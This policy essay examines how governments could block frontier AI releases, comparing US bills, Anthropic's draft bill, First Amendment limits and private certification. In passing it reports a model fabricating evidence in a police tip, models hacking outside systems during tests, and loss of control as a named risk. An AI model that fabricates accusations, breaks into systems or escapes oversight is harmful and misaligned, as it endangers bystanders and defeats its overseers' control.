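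The EU's definition comes a little closer. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering, among other things, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A false accusation that led to an arrest in Lyon might qualify, but a tip that the Philadelphia police never acted on almost certainly doesn't, even if the Act applies to what Claude was doing.

Suppose instead that the tip had named a real man and that officers had injured him while searching his home. If Haiku 4.5 is above California's threshold, this could count as a loss of control causing bodily injury, and Anthropic would have had 15 days to report it. As with drug reports, the 15 days start only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that noticed after seven weeks and reported a week later would meet the deadline. New York's 72-hour deadline would shorten the week between discovery and reporting, but not the seven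 weeks before it.

The US reporting rule for medical devices also covers dangerous malfunctions that hurt nobody, so it would have been more likely to apply to the real tip. A model that invents evidence in murder cases could plausibly cause a serious injury the next time.

Even a timely report might not have reached the people who needed it. California's ordinary incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and the EU's go to the AI Office, and neither law requires the developer to notify an organisation deceived by its model. The Philadelphia police would have been entitled to direct notice only under a rule like California's 24-hour one. That rule applies when someone's life or safety is in imminent danger, and it lets the developer choose which suitable authority to tell.

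## Who could block a model under the bills before the US Congress?

California and New York require developers to report on their models, but neither state lets its officials refuse a launch. The federal government held back models in 2026 through an export law and an informal request. Several bills would give it explicit power to block a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious ones as of 4 December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. These three bills, none of which is law, would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

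### The three main bills

The FRONTIER Act has two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first in July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version lets developers launch models without prior approval, but the Commerce Secretary can halt a model in an emergency. Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking. The July version would override state laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, whereas the revision would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

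Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require prior approval for every release of an advanced model. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and said the law should require all of them to do so, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

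Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. The draft would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISSI, formerly called CAISI) limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so Northmoor would pay for more of the harm that Tarn causes and have less reason to launch it recklessly.

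The table gives the July text for the FRONTIER Act. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model? | The developer; a private verifier checks the safeguards of the largest developers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who decides? | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary steps in | The government | The developer, within federal standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
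| What is the default? | Release | No release without approval | No use before testing; then release if the model meets the standards and the Secretary doesn't block it |
| How long may it take? | No review before launch; an emergency order lasts up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | – | – |
| On what grounds can the government block? | Imminent catastrophic risk | Danger | Failure to meet the standards, or unacceptable danger |
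| What appeal is there? | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal court | – | The sponsors promise "due process" |
| Does it cover internal deployment? | Yes | The approval rule concerns release | Yes |
| When do the powers start? | Emergency orders at once; verifiers perhaps 18 months later | – | Emergency orders almost at once; most other powers after 18 months |
| Status in December 2026 | July text in committee; Trahan has put forward a revision | Announced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

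### How an emergency order would work

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the Commerce Secretary the power to block a model. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement. The Secretary can order a suspension or restriction of a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold for a catastrophe is the same as in California's law: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

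"Imminent" may be a weaker condition than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to harm on that scale. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A court might still require some urgency, because the word would otherwise add very little.

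The Secretary begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, though the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why there is no time. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of that request. At the hearing, the government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary can then replace the provisional order with a final one, which requires written findings, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed if new findings support it.

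Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary could therefore halt a launch for 45 days and let the order lapse, and the developer would never get a ruling on whether the halt was justified. The bill limits this tactic by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts. The federal district court in Washington can review a final order and set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful, a test that usually favours the government. The order stays in force during the case unless the court pauses it. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to ten years in prison.

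This is much more orderly than the export-control letter that took Fable offline in June, which gave no explanation. An emergency order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it and three days to send a copy to Congress.

The July text also makes this procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might not have stopped the June letter, because Commerce could have argued that its reason was foreign military use, and it would not have stopped OpenAI from agreeing to a request.

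### Government evaluators or private verifiers?

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts both rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses to check AI developers. The idea was already in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June that led to the FRONTIER Act. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes that draft's safety requirements as transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection.

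Under the July text, the Under Secretary for AI Security licenses the verifiers. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had found the problem and the developer ignored its advice.

A developer must hire a verifier if it had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. The developer would presumably pay the verifier's fees, though the bill doesn't say so outright. It could also look for a lenient verifier among those licensed, as makers of medical devices can in Europe. The bill leaves most rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary and requires the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether verifiers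 are independent.

One clause requires the verifier to send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes to a final report before the government sees it. Another clause stops people harmed by a model from suing a licensed verifier that assessed it, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Without this protection, few organisations might take the job, since one missed catastrophe could bankrupt them. But it also removes a reason to be careful, and German law gives patients a better chance in claims against the certifiers of medical devices.

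The verifier judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Including benefits deals with one weakness of Amodei's proposal, under which reviewers would measure only danger. But the balance between benefits and risk is very hard to estimate, and there is no agreed method for measuring even the risk. The Secretary's test for an emergency order doesn't mention benefits.

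The verifier can't block a model. It recommends corrections, and if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the Secretary does nothing, the model stays in use. The verifier also has no set role in a launch. It must report at least every six months, so a developer could release a model between reports, although the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

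The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would have no customers to lose, and they would test each model before its first use. It is less clear whether the government could staff them. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to LawAI, a research institute. That is about ten times the centre's present budget, and it was meant for supervising private auditors. Testing every frontier model directly would probably cost more. A president could also influence government evaluators more easily than private verifiers, which is a concern now that senior officials from the centre are moving to the White House. Private verifiers would still need a licence from Commerce, though.

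Neither system would start quickly. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If everyone used the full time, the two periods would also add up to about 18 months, plus the time needed to license the first verifier.

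### Other ways to design the power

An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, also prohibits release by default. Advanced systems would stay off the market until they met the bill's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill would put the Department of Energy in charge and give it 90 days to set up standardised and classified testing (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The department already handles nuclear weapons secrets, so it could run tests that a private verifier couldn't.

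*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another Senate draft, which combined a power to block models with a duty of care for developers and would have overridden state laws. A separate bill proposed an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models, compared with 30 days in the June executive order. That bill was blocked in the Senate on 29 September.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers emergencies after a model's launch. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, and would require companies to build the technical means to do so (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office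 of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A kill switch would work on the developer's own servers but not reliably on published weights, since users could remove it.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

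Under Anthropic's draft bill, Commerce would have to ask a judge to block a release, according to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary instead acts first, and a court may review the decision weeks later. Requiring a judge's order would be a good safeguard against politically motivated blocks, but unless the judge acted quickly, the model could stay in use while the government made its case. The government would also have to prove that the danger was imminent, using tests that experts still dispute.

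Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. This is plausible because, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the draft would effectively leave Commerce as the only agency able to stop a model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a similar exclusivity rule but in return lets the Secretary act much faster. Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft's policies "sensible" and said they came from proposals the company had promoted since June.

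### One disputed test under two bills

Suppose the FRONTIER Act's July text is law and its verifiers are working. Northmoor, a developer large enough to need a verifier, plans to release its model Tarn to the public on 15 June. On 1 June the verifier finishes a test in which Tarn broke into six of 40 copies of a hospital network. Northmoor objects that the verifier had switched off Tarn's safeguards, and that with them on, Tarn broke into none of the 40. The verifier answers that attackers often find ways around safeguards, and that no successes in 40 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 7%.

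If the verifier decides that its last favourable report no longer holds but that the risk isn't imminent, the bill sets these deadlines:

- 8 June: the verifier sends a new report to Northmoor and the Under Secretary.
- 15 June: Northmoor explains to the verifier how it will respond.
- 22 June: the verifier gives its opinion on whether that response is adequate.
- 29 June: Northmoor sends its response and the opinion to the Under Secretary.

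Northmoor can lawfully launch Tarn on 15 June, a week before the verifier has to say whether the safeguards are good enough.

If the verifier instead judges the risk imminent, it must refer the case to the Secretary by 4 June. Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on 8 June. The order could be narrow, for example keeping Tarn from the public while the twenty hospitals and security firms continue their preview. Northmoor could ask for a hearing by 18 June and would get a decision by 18 July. The order would lapse by 23 July unless the Secretary had issued a final one. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether the verifier and then the Secretary judge the risk imminent, which the test result doesn't settle.

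Northmoor couldn't defend Tarn by showing that a rival's model gives out the same information, because the bill exempts public information only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model. Several companies' own safety frameworks are less strict about risks that rivals already pose.

Under the SAFE AI Act, once all its powers were in force, government evaluators would run the test in February, before Northmoor's engineers started using Tarn. Engineers often use versions without safeguards, so six in 40 would be the relevant figure for internal use, while none in 40 would matter more for the public launch in June. A federal standard would determine whether either figure was too high, so Northmoor would be arguing with the government instead of a company it had hired. Even if Tarn met the standard, the Secretary could block its release as unacceptably dangerous. But if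 the test took place in the first 18 months after the law passed, the government would probably have only its emergency power, and the dispute would again be about how serious and immediate the danger was.

The FRONTIER Act would regulate the December release of Tarn's weights more closely than California's law would. The bill counts publishing weights as a substantial modification, so Northmoor would need a new transparency report. Northmoor could still publish the report and the weights at the same time. An emergency order the next day would bind Northmoor and anyone acting together with it, but would come too late for copies already downloaded.

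### What happens to the bills in January

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then dies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is unlikely to pass in the time left. Its latest action was its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If they don't pass by then, the MONITOR Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would also have to be reintroduced under new bill numbers. The deadline affects the SAFE AI Act least, because it is still a draft. Its sponsors were asking experts for comments and working with the relevant committees when they released the outline, according to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

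Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help the three main bills pass, since Democrats lead all of them. That won't be enough by itself, because a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the three have only one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE AI Act. President Trump could also veto a bill. He rejected even a 90-day review in his own executive order, so he may well oppose a law that lets officials hold back a model indefinitely.

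## Should a government be able to block a release?

The three main bills before Congress would each let officials stop a launch, and their sponsors will probably have to start again in January. That leaves time for a more basic question, which is whether a government should have this power at all. The usual argument for a public veto has three premises and a conclusion:

- A model can harm people who never chose to use it.
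- Competition rewards the company that releases early.
- Paying damages afterwards can't repair a catastrophe.
- Therefore a body with no stake in the launch should be able to stop it.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for a compulsory review of every frontier model before release and a ban on releasing any that fail. Sexton denies wanting to give the government a standing veto, arguing that it already has one. But a review that every model must pass is prior approval, which is stronger than a veto. The memo cites cars, medicines and nuclear technology as precedents. Cars are a poor precedent because US carmakers themselves certify that their new cars meet the safety standards.

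The Center for American Progress proposes a weaker power. The president could temporarily restrict a model but would have to disclose the decision. A court could review the decision, and Congress might be able to override it.

### Do the premises hold?

Many ordinary products can hurt bystanders, and the law usually responds by punishing whoever misuses them. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* compares AI with electricity, aviation and teenage drivers, and asks whether a proposed rule targets the point where the risk arises. If a thief uses Tarn to break into a hospital's network, perhaps the police should go after the thief, but network attackers are often anonymous or abroad, and sometimes no person intended the attack. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, for example, all hacked outside systems during tests (Taylor 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*).

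Those incidents support the premise about bystanders, but a government that could block only releases would have acted too late to prevent them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, suggested in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that someone should assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps quarterly, whether or not the company plans to release them.

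The premise about competition seems to conflict with the launches that companies have cancelled or postponed by choice. However, some of the best support for it comes from Dean Ball, a critic of the government's current approach who is moving to OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reports Ball's argument that developers recover the cost of training a model in its first few months on general sale. Ball uses this to argue against delay, but it also means that a company that finds a problem a week before launch must give up some of its most profitable weeks to fix it.

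Liability for damages can also prevent harm, because the fear of a lawsuit can make a company careful. This works for harms that the company can afford to pay for. Suppose Tarn has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and Northmoor is worth $40 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but Northmoor can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $40 million, or 8% of the expected harm. If the possible damage were $10 billion, a court could make Northmoor pay for all of it. The premise therefore supports a veto over models that might cause a catastrophe, but not over models that could only cause smaller harms, such as those from bad tax advice.

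Even if all three premises are true, they show only that someone besides the developer should have a say, not that it should be a government. A government official may want to avoid blame, please a superior or win an election. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether a government should be able to block a release. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a deployment, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal couldn't block one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

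### Could officials judge a model well, and quickly enough?

The first worry is that the government would lack expertise. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, guesses that the United States has at most 500 top-tier AI researchers, and doubts that any would leave a developer to work for the government. Sexton thinks money would help and wants Congress to give the Commerce Department's testing centre at least $100 million a year. The memo puts the centre's current budget at $15 million, somewhat above the Associated Press's figure.

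Private reviewers face the same shortage. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff a demanding system of private audits. Lack of expertise is therefore a reason to doubt any outside review, whether governmental or private. A government also has easier access than private reviewers do to classified information about who might misuse a model. And it could require the developer to run the tests, as the FDA requires of drug companies, so that it needed only enough experts to judge the results.

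Large companies might also capture the reviewer, influencing it until it serves them instead of the public. In a discussion summarised by the law professor Nita Farahany, a speaker named Ho warned that some calls for regulation may protect profitable business models. Limits on open weights, for instance, would help companies that sell access to closed models. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) makes a similar accusation against Anthropic.

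Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by applying costly rules only to the largest developers, but those companies also have the most lobbyists. Leaving oversight to private bodies doesn't avoid capture either. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims now rest entirely on tests run by the companies or by evaluators they chose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to developers, a developer couldn't punish a strict one by hiring someone else.

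Delay is easier to quantify. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objects that a 90-day review would last longer than a whole product cycle. In the first section's example, Tarn's public launch would produce $700 million in benefits and $1 billion in expected harm. Suppose both arrive evenly over six months, after which a better model replaces Tarn even if its launch was delayed. A 30-day review would then withhold about $117 million in benefits and avoid about $167 million in harm, while a 90-day review would withhold $350 million and avoid $500 million. On these figures, either review would be worthwhile even if it found nothing. For a safer model with the same benefits and $100 million in expected harm, a 30-day review would avoid only about $17 million in harm by waiting. Even if it then removed all of the remaining danger, it would prevent $100 million in harm in total, which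 is less than the $117 million in benefits it withheld.

Reviewing every model therefore makes sense only if a quick first check can pick out the dangerous ones. Sexton admits that agencies can be very slow, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. Ball predicted that month that the government's approach would "break the AI industry within three to six months". That hasn't happened so far, but officials lifted the restrictions within weeks, so the prediction remains untested.

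Delay can also keep a useful tool from defenders. One answer is to let them use the model while the public waits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) describes Project Glasswing, in which companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft worked to patch flaws found by Mythos, a model Anthropic had not released generally. Sexton would make such early access part of every review. But early access tends to go to organisations that are already powerful.

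### Would a ruling party abuse the power?

The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and refuses the Democrats the same access. In the other, a president holds back one company's model but lets a rival in which the president's family has invested go ahead. The administration's treatment of Anthropic makes both cases more plausible. During a dispute over military uses of Claude, the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk". The political scientist Yascha Mounk called this "really quite extraordinary", because the government usually reserves the label for companies such as Huawei that the Chinese state effectively controls.

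Supporters of a public veto reply that officials can block a release even if no law is passed, as they did with two companies' models in 2026. Sexton asks whether the officials would have done the same if someone had reported a flaw in a similar OpenAI model. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complains that even the officials didn't know what a developer had to do to get a model cleared. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the power to punish developers needs clear limits just as urgently as the developers do.

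In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) compares these events to an imaginary country with no drug regulator. A company there releases a promising medicine without using the government's voluntary safety check. A few patients end up in hospital, and the angry government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks, the country has gone from almost no regulation to extremely strict and unpredictable regulation.

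The reply is persuasive only if a new law replaces the informal powers. A president who had both could use the statute against one company and private pressure against another. The exclusivity rule in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would remove some of the informal powers, but officials could still make informal requests that a nervous company might grant.

### What can a national veto do about foreign models?

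Stout (2026) reports in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that even sceptics rated Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model released in July, close to the best. No US official could have blocked that release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open weights work only at certain chokepoints.

A national veto therefore gives temporary protection, and how long it lasts depends on how far ahead the blocked model is. If a foreign developer will publish an equivalent in four months, a US refusal protects people for four months at most. That may be long enough for hospitals to fix the flaws Tarn can find, if they have some access to it. If a foreign equivalent is already available, a refusal mostly deprives law-abiding users of a tool. A reviewer should therefore ask what attackers can already download, although this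 gives developers an excuse for a risky launch, one that several of their own safety frameworks already contain.

### When is a release rule a prior restraint?

A government has the most reason to block a release in advance when the weights are open, because nobody can recall them. Open weights may also have the best claim to protection as speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, and courts are particularly suspicious of a *prior restraint*, which stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards.

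Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints from administrative ones. A classic prior restraint bans particular speech outright. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), for example, the Supreme Court overturned a court order that Minnesota had obtained against a scandal-mongering newspaper. Courts presume that such a ban is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. An administrative prior restraint requires people to get permission before they speak, and courts can uphold it if the procedure protects them well enough. Mark and Scher think courts would treat approval rules for AI models as administrative restraints, if the First Amendment applies to models at all.

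The main case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without asking, and the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system gave exhibitors too little protection against delay. It required three safeguards:

- The censor may hold up a film only for a short, fixed time before a court rules.
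- The court must decide promptly.
- The censor, not the exhibitor, must start the court case and prove that the film is unprotected.

Courts have since relaxed these requirements for licences that don't depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large park events, the Supreme Court required only adequate standards to guide officials and effective court review. A rule that blocked Tarn because it can break into hospital networks would probably face this lighter test, since it concerns what the model does. Blocking Tarn for criticising the president would target its message, and laws that do so face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest, as AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* explains.

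This table applies the safeguards from both cases to the export-control letter that took Fable offline and to two of the bills described earlier.

| Safeguard | Export-control letter, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear standard | None published | Imminent catastrophic risk, defined by deaths, injuries or damage | Foreseeable and imminent risk from three named dangers |
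| A short limit on blocking before a court rules | None | 45 days for a provisional order; a final order then lasts 90 days at a time | No block until a judge orders one |
| Prompt review by a court | Only on narrow grounds | After a final order; earlier only on constitutional grounds | A judge decides at the start |
| The government must go to court | No | No; the developer must sue | Yes |

If a court treated the models as speech, the letter would fail every one of these tests. The FRONTIER Act would do better but might still fall short if *Freedman* applied in full. Anthropic's draft comes closest to satisfying *Freedman*, but it would leave a dangerous model in use until a judge acts.

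### Are model weights speech?

No binding precedent settles whether a government may block a release. The nearest case concerns Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who needed a government licence to publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code. The panel did not decide whether the same protection covered object code, which a computer runs and people can barely read. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules.

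In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, but not the weights, which resemble object code. Their reading of the Bernstein case is a little too confident, because the panel left open whether object code is protected. The paper's sponsor also describes the paper as a starting point and says the topic is outside the sponsor's expertise. But Rozenshtein (2024) reaches the same view of weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. He argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions to a machine.

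Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to the strongest protection. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases part of its case on the public's right to information. This may be a better argument than one about weights, because it doesn't depend on treating billions of numbers as a message. Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) rejects protection for a model's answers too. Mark and Scher argue that the answers may count as speech by the user, but probably not by the model itself.

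Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a 2024 essay on a California bill, treats general-purpose models as tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech. A safety rule would then have to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict expression no more than that interest requires. The essay compares such a rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. A regulator that rejected every application unread, or set a standard that no model could meet, would probably lose in court.

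*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licence for weights should include First Amendment protections, such as clear standards, deadlines and quick access to a judge, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This seems sensible because these protections would also make it harder for officials to punish critics.

A licence must also satisfy administrative law. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make a decision of vast economic or political significance, so Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules would require a new statute. Constitutional due process may also entitle a developer to notice and a hearing, depending on when the law gives the developer a right to build or release a model. Mark and Scher advise legislators to define that right in the statute.

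### Regulating the developer instead of each model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the rules to large developers rather than to particular models. A law that covers every model above a set amount of training computation soon goes out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the usual threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It is also hard to define what counts as training computation. For example, a regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the computation used to produce artificial training data.

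Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies that pass a threshold such as a set level of annual spending on AI research. If Northmoor passed it, the law could cover everything the company does, including its engineers' use of Tarn in March, its protection of technical secrets and its checks for sabotage by staff. This broad coverage fits the evidence that much of the danger arises before release. The main weakness is that a small company with a cheap breakthrough might fall below the threshold.

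This approach settles whom the law covers, but not whether anyone can block a launch. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how strict the rules should be, so a regulator that supervised Northmoor as a whole could still have the power to stop Tarn. Ball's June essay proposes that private auditors certified by the government check each developer against its own safety framework, and that officials not review models themselves. Under this plan, Northmoor could launch Tarn over an auditor's objections unless its own framework promised otherwise.

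### Private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a fuller alternative to a public regulator. The government would license several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods, and a developer could choose one to oversee it. If the developer met a heightened standard of care, it could no longer be sued for damages over customers' misuse of its models. Ball argues that competing bodies could try different approaches, and his proposal includes safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient.

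A certifier couldn't block a launch, but it could withhold the certificate and so leave the developer exposed to lawsuits. How well this works depends on how much the developer fears being sued. In the example above, Northmoor expected to lose only $40 million from a possible catastrophe with an expected cost of $500 million. It wouldn't spend more than $40 million to remove that liability, even if $100 million of extra safeguards would eliminate the danger entirely. The incentive to get certified is therefore weakest for the most serious disasters. Victims would also lose a way to get compensation from a certified developer.

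States are experimenting with compulsory private audits instead. Illinois passed a law in July that requires auditors to check whether companies keep their own promises. Irwin reports that a Massachusetts bill, still under negotiation in November, would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. The auditors would see models in advance and could make recommendations.

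### What evidence could settle, and what it couldn't

Several of these disputes are about facts. If the Commerce Department's testing centre published its forecasts of what each model would do and later compared them with real incidents, outsiders could judge its competence. If its budget grew, they could also see within a year or two whether it could hire good people. Researchers can also measure how long foreign developers take to match a US model, and how much a month's delay harms users and defenders. Such evidence could change the minds of people who oppose a public veto because they think it would be slow or useless.

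The disagreement over a government veto is partly about whom to trust. Two people could agree that a reviewer would catch most dangerous models and that a president would occasionally misuse the power, yet disagree about the veto because one is more afraid of a reckless company and the other of a vindictive government. Past conduct is relevant to both fears, but a law outlasts today's executives and officials. Sexton and Ball both object to how the government held back Fable. Sexton concludes that officials need a proper procedure for blocking models, while Ball concludes that they should certify auditors and not intervene on the models themselves.

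## What happens when several bodies hold a veto?

Launching a frontier model may soon require approval from several bodies, such as a board committee, a private verifier and a government agency. Each could catch a dangerous model that the others missed, but each could also block a safe one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging reviewers who make mistakes. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a "polyarchy" one approval is enough. With equally skilled reviewers, a hierarchy rejects more good projects and a polyarchy accepts more bad ones.

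The bodies that each hold a veto over Northmoor's model Tarn form a hierarchy, because all of them must approve its deployment. Rival developers form a polyarchy, because the public is exposed as soon as any one of them releases a similar model.

### What an extra veto gains and costs

Suppose each reviewer misses a dangerous model with probability m, wrongly objects to a safe one with probability f, and makes mistakes independently of the others. A dangerous model gets past n vetoes only if all n reviewers miss the danger, which has probability

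m^n

A safe model gets through only if nobody objects. Each reviewer lets it pass with probability 1 − f, so all n do with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

The table sets m at 0.3 and f at 0.1, and assumes that one model in 20 is dangerous. All three numbers are invented.

| Vetoes | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model | The last veto added pays if a dangerous release costs more than |
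|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.30 | 0.10 | About 3 times a wrongful block |
| Two | 0.09 | 0.19 | About 8 times |
| Three | 0.027 | 0.271 | About 24 times |

To see where the last column comes from, imagine 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. A second veto cuts dangerous releases from 15 to 4.5 but raises the number of safe models blocked from 95 to 180.5, so it blocks about eight more safe models for each additional dangerous one it stops. A third veto stops only about three more dangerous models and blocks 77 more safe ones. Each further veto multiplies the break-even figure by (1 − f)/m, which is three here, so a fourth would be worthwhile only if stopping one dangerous model justified blocking more than about 73 safe ones.

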